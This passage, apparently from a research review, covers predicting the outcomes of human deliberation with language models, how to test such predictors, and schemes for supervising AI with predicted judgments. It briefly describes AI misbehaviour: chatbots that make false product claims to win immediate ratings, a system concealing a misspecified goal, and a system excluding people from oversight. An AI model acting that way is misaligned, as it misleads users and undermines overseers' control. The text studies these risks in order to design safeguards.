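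Another difficulty is that the models' answers also shifted after irrelevant text. In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and the average shift on the original five statements was −0.75 for both models. Reading such articles presumably does not improve people's opinions of their political opponents. Some of the change in the main experiment may likewise come from the longer prompt, but it is hard to say how much without a measure of how much the answers vary anyway.

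### A weekend compared with a briefing

The most serious problem is that the people and the agents were treated differently. The human figures come from before and after the whole event in Dallas, a long weekend in which participants stayed in the same moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of competing experts. The agents only received the briefing. Wali and Tayyab call the two treatments identical when describing their method, but concede in their list of limitations that the treatments were not equivalent.

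The difference probably matters a great deal. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They attribute the warmer feelings between the parties to contact on equal terms and to working together on questions for the experts. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, similarly told Stanford News (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings".

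Nobody knows how much America in One Room's participants would have changed after only reading the briefing at home. If they would have hardly changed, DeepSeek V3's near-zero shift, which Wali and Tayyab count as a failure, was the closest match of the five models. GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to explain as an effect of reading alone. Fishkin and colleagues warn that information alone can make partisans more entrenched, but Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and 10,100 people that found almost no such effect.

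Wali and Tayyab also simulated some discussion by letting agents see other agents' responses before answering again. This brought GPT-5.1's shift closer to people's, from +0.50 to +0.17, but increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift on their original measure.

Wali and Tayyab advise holding a small real deliberative poll first, comparing the agents' changes with people's, and correcting for any consistent overshoot. This is sensible, but one correction factor may not be enough. By their count, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to people on four of the five statements about "those people", but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. A small poll about policy could therefore make the model look fairly reliable and miss its worst errors.

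### Real people talking to a language model

Replacing only some of the deliberation seems to work better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) kept the human participants and replaced the rest of the event with a chatbot. The study recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six language models and one of 12 topics, such as tax reform or how human-like chatbots should be. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, while the others talked to it about travel. Everyone rated a set of policy proposals before and after the conversation.

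The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room, so Hewitt and colleagues could compare the average change on each proposal with the change at the original event. The two changes were positively associated for the America in One Room polls (p = 0.02) and for Meta's Community Forum on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no association among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversation seems to be responsible. It made little difference which of the six models people talked to.

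Hewitt and colleagues want a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence on its users is healthy. They don't present their method as a way to forecast polls, but it could serve as one. The conversations took participants roughly 500 hours in total, or a little over 40 hours per topic, compared with thousands of hours for a deliberative poll. Since the participants are real, researchers also don't have to invent their initial opinions or the reactions of people like them.

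The forecasts might still be rough. A significant association means that proposals which gained more support in one setting tended to gain more in the other, but it doesn't measure how close the predicted percentages would be to the actual ones. The comparison also spans several years, during which the arguments may have changed. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for that reason, although some of the largest shifts in Dallas were on immigration.

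The conversations also failed to narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, an important effect of deliberation. In the original polls, the average gap shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). Opinions overall had moved closer together in the polls but became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the increase was not clearly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but did not test this. The result would also fit the view that people become less polarised partly by meeting each other. A forecast based on such conversations could correctly predict which way average opinion would move and still overstate how divided the public would remain.

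### Asking for the forecast directly

A language model can also forecast a deliberation without acting it out. The researcher describes the participants, their answers to the first survey, the briefing and the procedure, and asks the model to predict the final percentages. This avoids several of the problems above. The forecast starts from the participants' real initial opinions, which an organiser can collect with an ordinary survey. The model can answer "61%" directly instead of having hundreds of agents each choose a side. It can also use what it has learned about the results of earlier deliberative polls, which an agent playing a participant would have no reason to mention.

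The Shin-Kori experiment offers some indirect support for this approach. The models were good at identifying which groups were more supportive but bad at estimating how many supporters each group had. A forecaster that already has the first survey's figures needs only to predict whose views will shift and by how much. But neither Jang and colleagues nor Wali and Tayyab asked a model for such a forecast. The only direct question about an outcome was about the Shin-Kori verdict, and the correct answers came from memory.

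Social science experiments could provide many more cases for comparing the two approaches, since they also measure how a treatment changes people's answers. Simulation has had trouble with these experiments too. Wali and Tayyab cite work by Pate and colleagues, who used language models to try to replicate studies of *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. The models did not reproduce the human pattern. They were again standing in for participants, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have forecast the studies' results if asked.

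Even if models could directly forecast the results of ordinary survey experiments well, that accuracy would carry over only partly to deliberation. In many of these experiments, people read a short text and answer immediately, so the researcher can put the entire treatment in a prompt. In Dallas, the treatment included discussion with a dozen strangers, and nobody knew beforehand what they would say. DeliberationBench falls between the two, because its participants had a written conversation with a chatbot. A researcher could ask a model to predict the average change on each of the 65 proposals, have persona agents hold the same conversations, and compare both sets of predictions with the real changes. Comparing them with the original polls too would show how much less accurate they are when people deliberate with each other instead of with a chatbot. The models must not have seen the results,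 so the study would need either new polls or models trained before the old polls took place.

Such a test should include polls in which opinion moved and polls in which it did not. Assuming no change would have worked well for the poll on the two reactors, but would have overestimated Republican support for accepting fewer refugees by 31 points. A direct forecast is useful if it can predict whether opinion will move in the next poll.

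## How to test a predictor of deliberation

A predictor can score well without having learned anything about how people deliberate, for example because hardly anyone changed their mind or because its training data included the results. The table lists the main tests and the mistake each one guards against.

| Test | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare the predictor with simple forecasts | Crediting it with accuracy that needs no model |
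| Repeat some of the deliberations | Blaming it for noise that no model could predict |
| Hold back whole groups of people, questions, topics and dates | Taking memory for foresight |
| Check its stated probabilities on new kinds of case | Trusting confident forecasts where its training no longer applies |
| Assess the deliberation itself | Learning to forecast the results of a poor discussion |
| Hold real deliberations on a random sample of cases | Reporting a total with a consistent error |

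### Simple forecasts to beat

The simplest forecast is that everyone will keep their first answer. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal before and after a weekend of discussion. At first, 60 support it. Over the weekend, 10 supporters and 12 opponents change their minds, so 62 support it at the end.

| Forecast | Total support | Individuals right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 78% | 0.220 |
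| The average (62%) for everyone | 62% | 62% | 0.236 |
| A model that names 22 switchers, 5 of them correctly | 62% | 66% | 0.340 |
| 83% for first supporters, 30% for first opponents | 62% | 78% | 0.167 |

More than a fifth of the people changed sides, yet predicting "no change" misses the total by only two points, because the switches nearly cancel. The model in the third row gets the total exactly right, and correctly predicts that 10 supporters will leave and 12 opponents will join. But 17 of the 22 people it picks as switchers stayed put, and it misses 17 who switched, which is about what picking at random would achieve. Researchers who have only a poll's totals, as Jang and colleagues did for the later Shin-Kori surveys, cannot detect this failure.

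The last row is the hardest baseline to beat. It combines each person's first answer with the usual rates at which supporters and opponents switch, so a predictor that cannot beat it has not learned who changes their mind. In the example, those rates come from the outcome itself, but a developer would have to estimate them from earlier deliberations.

Developers can also compare the predictor with people's guesses, but the choice of people matters. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They were far too optimistic, typically giving their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the conference accepted about 26%. Their rankings of their own papers were still somewhat informative: when someone had one paper accepted and another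 rejected, they had ranked the accepted one higher about two-thirds of the time. A fair human baseline would use people with no stake in the result, give them the same information as the predictor, and correct any constant optimism before comparing their guesses with the predictor's.

### Repeating the deliberation

If two comparable panels would reach different results on the same question, no single prediction can match both. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a predictor can get given this variation. A developer can estimate it by holding the same deliberation twice, with different but comparable people. Here are invented results for five questions, as percentages in favour.

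| Question | Panel A | Panel B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 70 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 35 | 31 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 55 | 43 | 12 | 144 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 48 | 54 | 6 | 36 |

The squared differences average 52.8. Both panels contribute noise to each difference, so a single panel accounts for half, or 26.4. Even a predictor that correctly predicted the average result of a thousand such panels would have a mean squared error of about 26 against any one of them, a typical miss of about 5 points. Suppose the real predictor's mean squared error is 49 and predicting "no change" gives 81. The predictor has then removed 32 of the roughly 55 units of error that any model could remove, or 59%. Five questions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for fifty.

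An organiser can compare two halves of one large panel whose discussion groups never met, which is cheaper than running a second panel. Each half is noisier than the full panel, so if members vary independently, the full panel's noise variance is a quarter of the average squared difference between the halves. This method underestimates how much the result would vary if the whole event were repeated, because both halves had the same briefing, experts and weekend.

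The best evidence on repeated panels comes from peer review. At NeurIPS, several reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and discuss it, and then a more senior researcher recommends a decision. In 2014, the conference's chairs had two separate committees judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and analysed 882 papers. The committees did not know that another committee had the same paper.

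The two committees reached different decisions on 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have differed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of the disagreements were borderline, and counting near-misses as agreement lowers the rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers the committees disagreed even though each was unanimous, so one committee's unanimity does not guarantee that another will agree.

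Discussion hardly helped. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European research grants, cites earlier studies with a similar finding: panel discussion reduced disagreement among the members without making the final score more reliable. (In the grants it analysed, reviewers already agreed closely before they met.)

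An ideal predictor can predict a committee's scores better than a second committee can, because it would output the average score that many committees would give, while the second committee's scores contain their own noise. If two committees' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, the ideal predictor correlates with either one at √r. For NeurIPS, that is √0.586, or about 0.77.

The same point applies to the professionals in GDPval, who agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, while the automated grader agreed with them on 66%. If every expert agrees on some comparisons and experts split evenly on the rest, no grader can agree with them more than 71% of the time. If instead experts split 82 to 18 on every comparison, two of them will still agree about 71% of the time, but a grader that always sides with the majority will agree with an expert 82% of the time. A developer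 can find out where the ceiling lies between 71% and 82% only by asking more than two experts about each comparison.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is much more common. In the NeurIPS experiment, predicting rejection for every paper would have been right 77.3% of the time, and copying the other committee's decision would have been right 77.0% of the time. The other committee's decision was still informative, because a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Squared error reflects this information. Giving every paper a 22.7% chance of acceptance produces a squared error of 0.176, and the committees' rate of agreement implies that an ideal predictor would score about 0.115. A model that scored 0.13 would therefore be doing very well.

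Individual judgments can be even noisier. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports several studies in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlated at about 0.2, though another study found 0.80. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging the scores of ten independent reviewers raises reliability to about 0.71, so a developer may do better to predict an average than one person's opinion. Information about the reviewers may be a poor substitute for averaging. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 grant reviews in Norway and found that most factors associated with agreement, including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, had small effects.

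Repeating a deliberation with the same people is harder, because they remember the first one. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein's *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021) reconvened juries to decide similar cases, changing the pseudonyms jurors saw so that they wouldn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial opinion. This would make verdicts easier to forecast from the first votes, but it doesn't show that the jurors deliberated well.

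### What to hold back

Developers should hold back whatever will be new when they use the predictor, which the random split in the 2018 experiment did not do.

If the predictor will be used on new people, the developer should hold back all the answers of some people for the test set. For group deliberation, the test set should contain entire discussion groups, because the final answers of five members help a lot in predicting the sixth member's. If the predictor will be used on new questions, the developer must hold back every answer to some questions. Even this can be too lenient, because questions on the same topic share arguments. A model trained on the results of America in One Room could use the large rise in Republicans' willingness to accept refugees to predict how their views changed on a related immigration question. A stricter test would hold back every question about immigration.

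These stricter tests need a lot of data. The 526 participants in Dallas and the 47 policy questions that Wali and Tayyab counted yield nearly 25,000 answers, but they cover only five topics at a single event. A developer who wants to know whether a predictor works on a new topic therefore has only five test cases, however many people attended.

Splitting the data by date imitates real use most closely. The developer trains the predictor on deliberations up to a certain year and tests it on later ones, when the arguments and the public mood may have changed.

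### Results the model has already seen

A split by date works only if the underlying language model's training data also ends before the test deliberations took place. Otherwise the results may *leak*, meaning that the outcome was in the model's original training data and its forecast partly repeats it. All six models in the Shin-Kori experiment had already learned the verdict, so a correct forecast from any of them would not have shown whether it could predict the next poll.

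A developer can first ask the model directly what happened in the deliberation. A correct answer suggests that the outcome was in its training data. A wrong answer doesn't rule this out, because the model may have been trained on commentary about a shift in opinion without being able to recall the figures. Changing the names in the case, as Jang and colleagues did with their fictional plant, helps only if no other details identify it.

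Another check is to compare older cases with recent ones. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) did this for models that scored speeches in the UK House of Commons. The models' scores matched a human coder's 58% of the time, both on speeches from 2020 to 2024 and on speeches from 2025, which were at or after the end of the models' training. Liu acknowledges that the models may still have seen some of the debates, but they could not have memorised the human scores, which Liu and a colleague produced for the study and had not published. Developers can likewise rule out memorised outcomes by testing a predictor on unpublished ones, even when the question itself is well known.

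The safest method is to record the forecast before the deliberation begins. If the predictor can search the web, it also needs a fixed cut-off date for search results, because otherwise it could find the answer in the news when the test is rerun months later. Public deliberative polls are too rare to provide many test cases soon, but a company that runs its own expert panels could collect cases every week.

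### Calibration when the cases change

A predictor that was calibrated in testing can become overconfident without any change to the model. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to its verdicts on two kinds of political claim. It is right about 95% of the claims that quote a plain statistic and 65% of those that omit some context. A test set with equal numbers of each yields 80% correct, which looks like perfect calibration. If users then submit nine claims with missing context for every plain one, the share of correct verdicts falls:

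0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%

If the developer can tell the two kinds of claim apart, the old test results are enough to correct the stated confidence, because the predictor's accuracy on each kind hasn't changed. But if claims with missing context have themselves become harder and accuracy on them has dropped to 50%, only new deliberations can reveal the drop. Running 100 new deliberations on cases where the predictor's stated confidence is 80% would measure its true accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points. That would probably reveal a fall to 68%, but could easily miss a fall to 76%.

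Checking calibration on held-out topics gives some warning of how reliable the predictor's confidence will be on new ones. If its 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time on familiar topics but only 60% of the time on a held-out topic, its confidence can't safely be used to decide which new cases need real deliberation.

### Whether the deliberation was any good

None of these tests would stop a predictor from learning to forecast the results of a bad discussion. An organiser can check whether participants know more facts afterwards, or count how many distinct reasons they can give for each side. For the discussion itself, the standard instrument is the *Discourse Quality Index* (DQI), with which trained coders score each speech on six dimensions. Liu's study used three:

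- *Level of justification*, from 0 to 3. A bare demand to ban facial recognition in public spaces scores 0, and an argument that links several premises scores 3.
- *Respect for groups*, from 0 for insulting a social group to 2 for affirming its dignity or contribution.
- *Counterarguments*, from 0 for ignoring opposing positions to 2 for engaging with the reasons behind them.

Two trained coders, one of them Liu, independently scored 200 speeches from debates on public safety. The table gives two measures of their agreement. Both correct for agreement by chance and equal 1 when the coders agree perfectly.

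| Dimension | Gwet's AC1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Kappa and AC1 differ because the scores on each dimension were concentrated on a single value, such as the middle score for respect and zero for counterarguments. Kappa deducts most of the agreement on such a common score as chance, while AC1 deducts much less. Liu planned to use kappa as the main measure and AC1 as a safeguard, but swapped them when this problem appeared.

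The low kappas are a real concern for anyone using the scores to tell good discussions from bad ones. On justification and respect, the coders agreed that most speeches were ordinary but not on which ones stood out. The lopsided scores don't fully explain the low kappas, since the second coder and a group of four language models reached a kappa of 0.57 on justification for the same speeches. On counterarguments, Liu gave the top score to 47.5% of the speeches, while the second coder gave it to 1%. Liu attributes this difference to the scoring guide, which does not specify whether reframing an objection counts as answering it.

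The language models' scores matched Liu's about as closely as the second coder's did, so using the models could make scoring much cheaper, but it would not make the guide any clearer. High scores also may not show that anyone listened. In the South Korean simulations, monologues by agents that never saw each other's contributions matched or beat the debates' scores for justification, respect and appeals to the common good. Discourse coding is therefore better for catching deliberations that went badly wrong, such as one where nobody gave reasons, than for ranking the rest.

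### Correcting a total with audits

Sometimes a developer needs only an overall figure, for example the share of an AI system's answers that people would approve after careful thought. Averaging the predictions would carry any consistent error into the result. Averaging only the audited cases, in which people really deliberated, would avoid that error but leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

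estimate = average prediction on the N unaudited cases − average of (prediction − outcome) on the n audited cases

Suppose the predictor estimates that people would approve 64% of 10,000 answers. On 100 audited answers, it predicted 66% approval, but people approved 60%. Its prediction was 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 64 − 6 = 58%.

The standard error of the estimate is

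√(s²/n + p²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and p is that of the predictions. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 100 audits alone give a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the predictions one of 0.4, the combined method gives

√(0.09/100 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.03

The 95% margin shrinks from about 10 points to 6. Reaching that precision with deliberation alone would take roughly 270 audits instead of 100.

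Few predictors of deliberation are likely to be this good. An error of 0.3 means that the model explains 64% of the variation in outcomes, whereas even an ideal predictor of the NeurIPS decisions could explain only about 35%, which would reduce the standard error by about a fifth. Combining audits with predictions therefore helps less when the noise ceiling is low.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on measurements from several sciences, but not on deliberation. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. For a question about income and health insurance, the reduction was smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. In every application, treating the predictions as real data gave an interval that missed the true value. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the method to language models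 that simulate survey respondents, which is closer to predicting deliberation.

The estimate is valid even if the predictor is inaccurate, but the developer would be better off without a predictor that is bad enough. For example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 would give a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.05 from audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions by how good they turn out to be.

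The guarantee requires the audited cases to come from the same population as the rest. They do not if people deliberated only on cases that looked doubtful or were easy to arrange. If every case had a known chance of being audited, the developer can correct for uneven selection by weighting each audited case by the inverse of that chance. In the earlier example of 400 deliberations, an audited case with a 25% chance of selection would count four times, and one with a 1 in 60 chance would count 60 times.

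The guarantee also fails if the predictor trained on the audited cases, because its errors on them will be unusually small and the correction will therefore be too small. Setting some audits aside for the correction avoids this, but those expensive labels then can't be used for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead train several versions of the model, each without a different portion of the labelled cases, and measure each version's errors on the portion it has not seen. They find this consistently more precise than setting a fixed share aside.

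The results of an old audit may not hold for new cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for some changes. For example, they used labels from 2013 to help count plankton in images from 2014, assuming that plankton had become more or less common but looked the same. The equivalent assumption about public opinion would often be wrong, because people's judgment of the same proposal can change within a year.

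If the same dozen people deliberated in all 100 audits, any peculiarity of that panel affects every outcome, so the audits are not independent and the formula will understate the uncertainty. The audits can also miss rare outcomes. If people would find a serious fault in one answer out of 200, there is about a 61% chance that 100 random audits will contain no such answer, and the correction then can't be used to estimate how many the predictor misses. Even a valid correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which of the other 10,000 forecasts are wrong.

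## Using predicted judgments to train and supervise AI systems

Developers can use predictions of slow judgments to train an AI system, to decide which of its actions to allow, or to choose which of its outputs people should examine. Most of these proposals are older than today's language models, and researchers have tested only parts of them.

RLHF needs only a small change to train on deliberated verdicts. The reward model learns from these verdicts instead of quick ratings, and regular audits supply new ones as the system's outputs change. Evans contrasts this with training on easily collected signals such as advertising revenue, stock prices or quick judgments. These signals correlate with slow judgments, so a system trained on them may score well on both for a while, but he expects the two to diverge eventually. He adds that training on slow judgments has to be competitive, which rules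 out a method that takes 20 times as long to train.

### Acting on a predicted verdict

An *approval-directed agent* uses predicted judgments while it works as well as in training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Before acting, the agent estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that its human overseer would give each possible action after considering it for a few hours. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't actually rate the actions, so he can oversee many such systems at once, and the agent can predict what he would decide after far more thought than he has time for.

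The drawback is that Arthur will not make a brilliant chess move if Hugh could not see its merit, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur performs. But Christiano expects mistakes in the set-up to do less damage than a wrongly specified goal would. If Hugh judged actions superficially, Arthur would do mediocre work and someone would notice, whereas a system pursuing the wrong goal might try to conceal the problem.

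Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully, because Arthur maximises an expected value. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing, and predicts that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh always rates the better option 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes making the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. With invented ratings of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. But if Arthur put the risk at 0.3% instead of 1%, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.997 and Arthur would cross. The scheme therefore needs Arthur's probabilities for rare disasters to be well calibrated, and there are few cases to test them on.

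Giving the imagined Hugh more time does not always improve his judgment. Christiano warns that someone who reflected for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and might even care less about the real world. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions is safer and easier to predict. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, but doesn't need to know more. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. If the system knows which one and the overseer doesn't, the overseer's rating can't favour the right choice. If the system doesn't know, an overseer who does is no help, because the system can't predict that overseer's rating.

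*Counterfactual oversight* adds some real consultations. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system follows these steps whenever it needs human feedback:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the decision and its context to a person, who may take hours to reply.
3. Whichever way the coin falls, it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

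A system that made a million decisions a day would consult people about ten of them. If each consultation took five hours of work, the total would be 50 hours a day, or enough work for six or seven people. The system doesn't wait for the reply, so it can buy an asset within seconds even if people take an afternoon to judge the purchase. The replies provide training data, and producing them keeps the overseers in practice. The system must not be able to predict which decisions will be randomly selected for review, because the reviewed decisions have to be representative of the rest.

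Under this scheme, a decision is bad either because the prediction was wrong or because a person would have made the same mistake. Christiano suggests a way to test whether the prediction is good enough for decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure. Researchers would record the context of each decision, have people deliberate on it at length afterwards, and check whether the AI system or the person on the spot had come closer to their conclusion. If the system came closer, the objection to automating the decision would be much weaker. However, the scheme cannot force a system to cooperate. A system with a reason to exclude people from the decision process would still have many opportunities to do so, and the predictor is one more component that can fail.

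### Predicting people who have AI help

Some questions are too hard for a person working alone, however long they take. *Iterated amplification*, also Christiano's proposal, has people answer such questions with AI help and trains predictors on the results:

1. A person answers questions that take an hour each. The developer trains a predictor to give the same answers within seconds.
2. The person takes harder questions, divides each into smaller ones, gets the predictor's answers to those and spends an hour combining them.
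3. The developer trains a second predictor on the combined answers. The person then uses it to tackle harder questions still.

The training step is called *distillation*. Ought sees the early rounds of distillation, in which the person has little help, as similar to predicting slow judgments. It hoped to learn how to distil judgments reliably by working on the 2018 datasets.

This method could save a lot of human work. If the person divides each question into ten, an answer from the second predictor replaces about 11 hours of human work, and an answer from a third predictor about 111, although no label takes anyone more than an hour. Errors can also multiply. If the first predictor is right 95% of the time and the conclusion depends on all ten of its answers, the conclusion is sound only about 60% of the time, unless the person notices the mistakes. In the next round, ten answers that are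 each 60% reliable would all be right less than 1% of the time. Few real questions depend on every one of their parts, but the person combining the answers needs some way to catch mistakes.

The evidence that people can judge an argument one step at a time is mixed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. According to *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, approval-directed agents and iterated amplification were separate foundations of Christiano's programme. Someone can therefore doubt iterated amplification and still want the approval-directed agents it was meant to produce.

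### Debate with a learned judge

In *debate*, two AI systems help a human judge by arguing against each other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of choosing a holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so the judge chooses Bali. The systems learn by playing this game repeatedly, with the verdict as the reward. The hope is that true arguments will win because an opponent can expose false ones, but this depends on how good the judges are.

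Such training needs far more debates than people have time to judge. A developer could have people judge some of them, train a predictor on their verdicts and use its predictions for the rest. In one respect, these verdicts should be easier to predict than the conclusions a person would reach through independent research. The transcript contains all the arguments that persuaded the judge, so the predictor doesn't have to guess what the judge would have found out.

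*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn from a judge's verdicts. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question and argues for its answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge rules on the transcript. The debaters never see the correct answer, and they don't know beforehand which arguments the judge will accept.

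Suppose the judge is reliable, meaning that the right answer always wins if the Proposer argues for it as well as possible. Lechner and colleagues define a number d for debaters that cooperate to learn the right answers. This number depends on the range of standards the judge might be applying. The debaters' best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, however many rounds there are, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

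Debaters that only try to win can do much worse, even with a reliable judge. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the right answer, but after the second, the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder then agrees, the judge approves the wrong answer, the Proposer has no reason to change it, and the mistake repeats in every later round.

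The usual objective allows such a lazy Responder, because in the worst case every Responder loses every debate. Lechner and colleagues recommend penalising *regret* instead, which counts only the defeats that the Responder could have avoided. In this example, doing so reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5. In another example, however, opponents that minimise regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

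Unreliable debate verdicts can lead to more mistakes than unreliable labels. When a model learns from ordinary labels in this kind of setting, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. With debate, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. Cooperating debaters have a strategy that keeps the expected total below 16kd, but on some problems no strategy is fundamentally better. In one simple problem, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If an average of 100 verdicts in 10,000 debates are wrong, they can expect at least 150 mistakes.

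Lechner and colleagues consider a fallible human judge, but a learned judge would add errors of its own. A predictor that matched people's verdicts 95% of the time would disagree with them on about 500 of 10,000 debates, on top of the cases the people themselves got wrong. These results describe worst cases, and ordinary training may go much better. They still suggest that a developer using debate should put more resources into making verdicts accurate than into holding more debates.

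### Ratings after the outcome

A person can also reach a better judgment by waiting to see what happens. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has access to the features of three products, but the customer sees only what the chatbot reveals. A rater who judges the conversation as soon as it ends may reward a false claim that a television has 8K resolution. In *hindsight simulation*, the customer first decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rater learns the outcome before judging the conversation. Raising false hopes then doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, because the outcome depends on the actual product.

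The language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the rater and the outcomes to produce 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with help from one of two chatbots and rate the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
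| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable product, less if the buyer overpays. People who used the conventionally trained chatbot therefore ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, although they were just as satisfied at first. Hindsight training also raised the model's average score on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while conventional training left it at 0.43.

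This is good evidence that the timing of a judgment matters for training. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the participants learned one decisive fact and did not have to think hard or discuss anything. The training also didn't use a forecast of human ratings that anyone had checked against people's slow judgments. The outcome was easy to simulate in this task, but it would be hard to forecast for advice about a career or a new law. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. They argue that errors in the simulated outcomes don't create an incentive for the chatbot to mislead people, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

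### Models that reason before they score

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this makes judgments more accurate in a range of fields, and that more computing time during judging helps further. *J1* (2025) describes judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason first, which outperformed several existing judges, including OpenAI's o1-mini. In *RM-R1* (2025), the model solves a reasoning problem itself before comparing two answers to it, and for ordinary conversation it first writes a list of criteria. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) compares an "intuitive" mode, in which the instructions forbid any analysis, with an "analytical" one.

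These modes resemble fast and slow judgment, but the model is reasoning for itself, not forecasting anyone else's reasoning. A reasoning model might check Romney's claim about government spending against the budgets and correctly conclude that it is false. A predictor for the 2018 experiment would have had to forecast the judgments of volunteers, who were often still unsure or mistaken when their time ended.

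A reward model learns to predict the kind of judgment recorded in its labels. The stated goal of *JudgeLRM* (2025) is to predict scores that agree with human judgments, and training rewards the model for matching reference scores. If such scores record first impressions, the model will learn to predict first impressions, however long it reasons.

| | Labels from fast judgments | Labels from slow judgments |
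|---|---|---|
| Model scores at once | The Atari reward model | The 2018 predictors |
| Model reasons first | A careful forecast of hurried raters | A careful forecast of people who deliberated |

Supervision by predicted deliberation requires the combination in the bottom right. A model's own reasoning may be a good substitute on questions where careful people nearly always find the right answer, such as whether a proof is valid, but it is a worse one where people remain mistaken or disagree about values. A developer can measure the difference by checking whether longer reasoning brings the model's scores closer to the verdicts of real deliberations.

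### Auditing a random few

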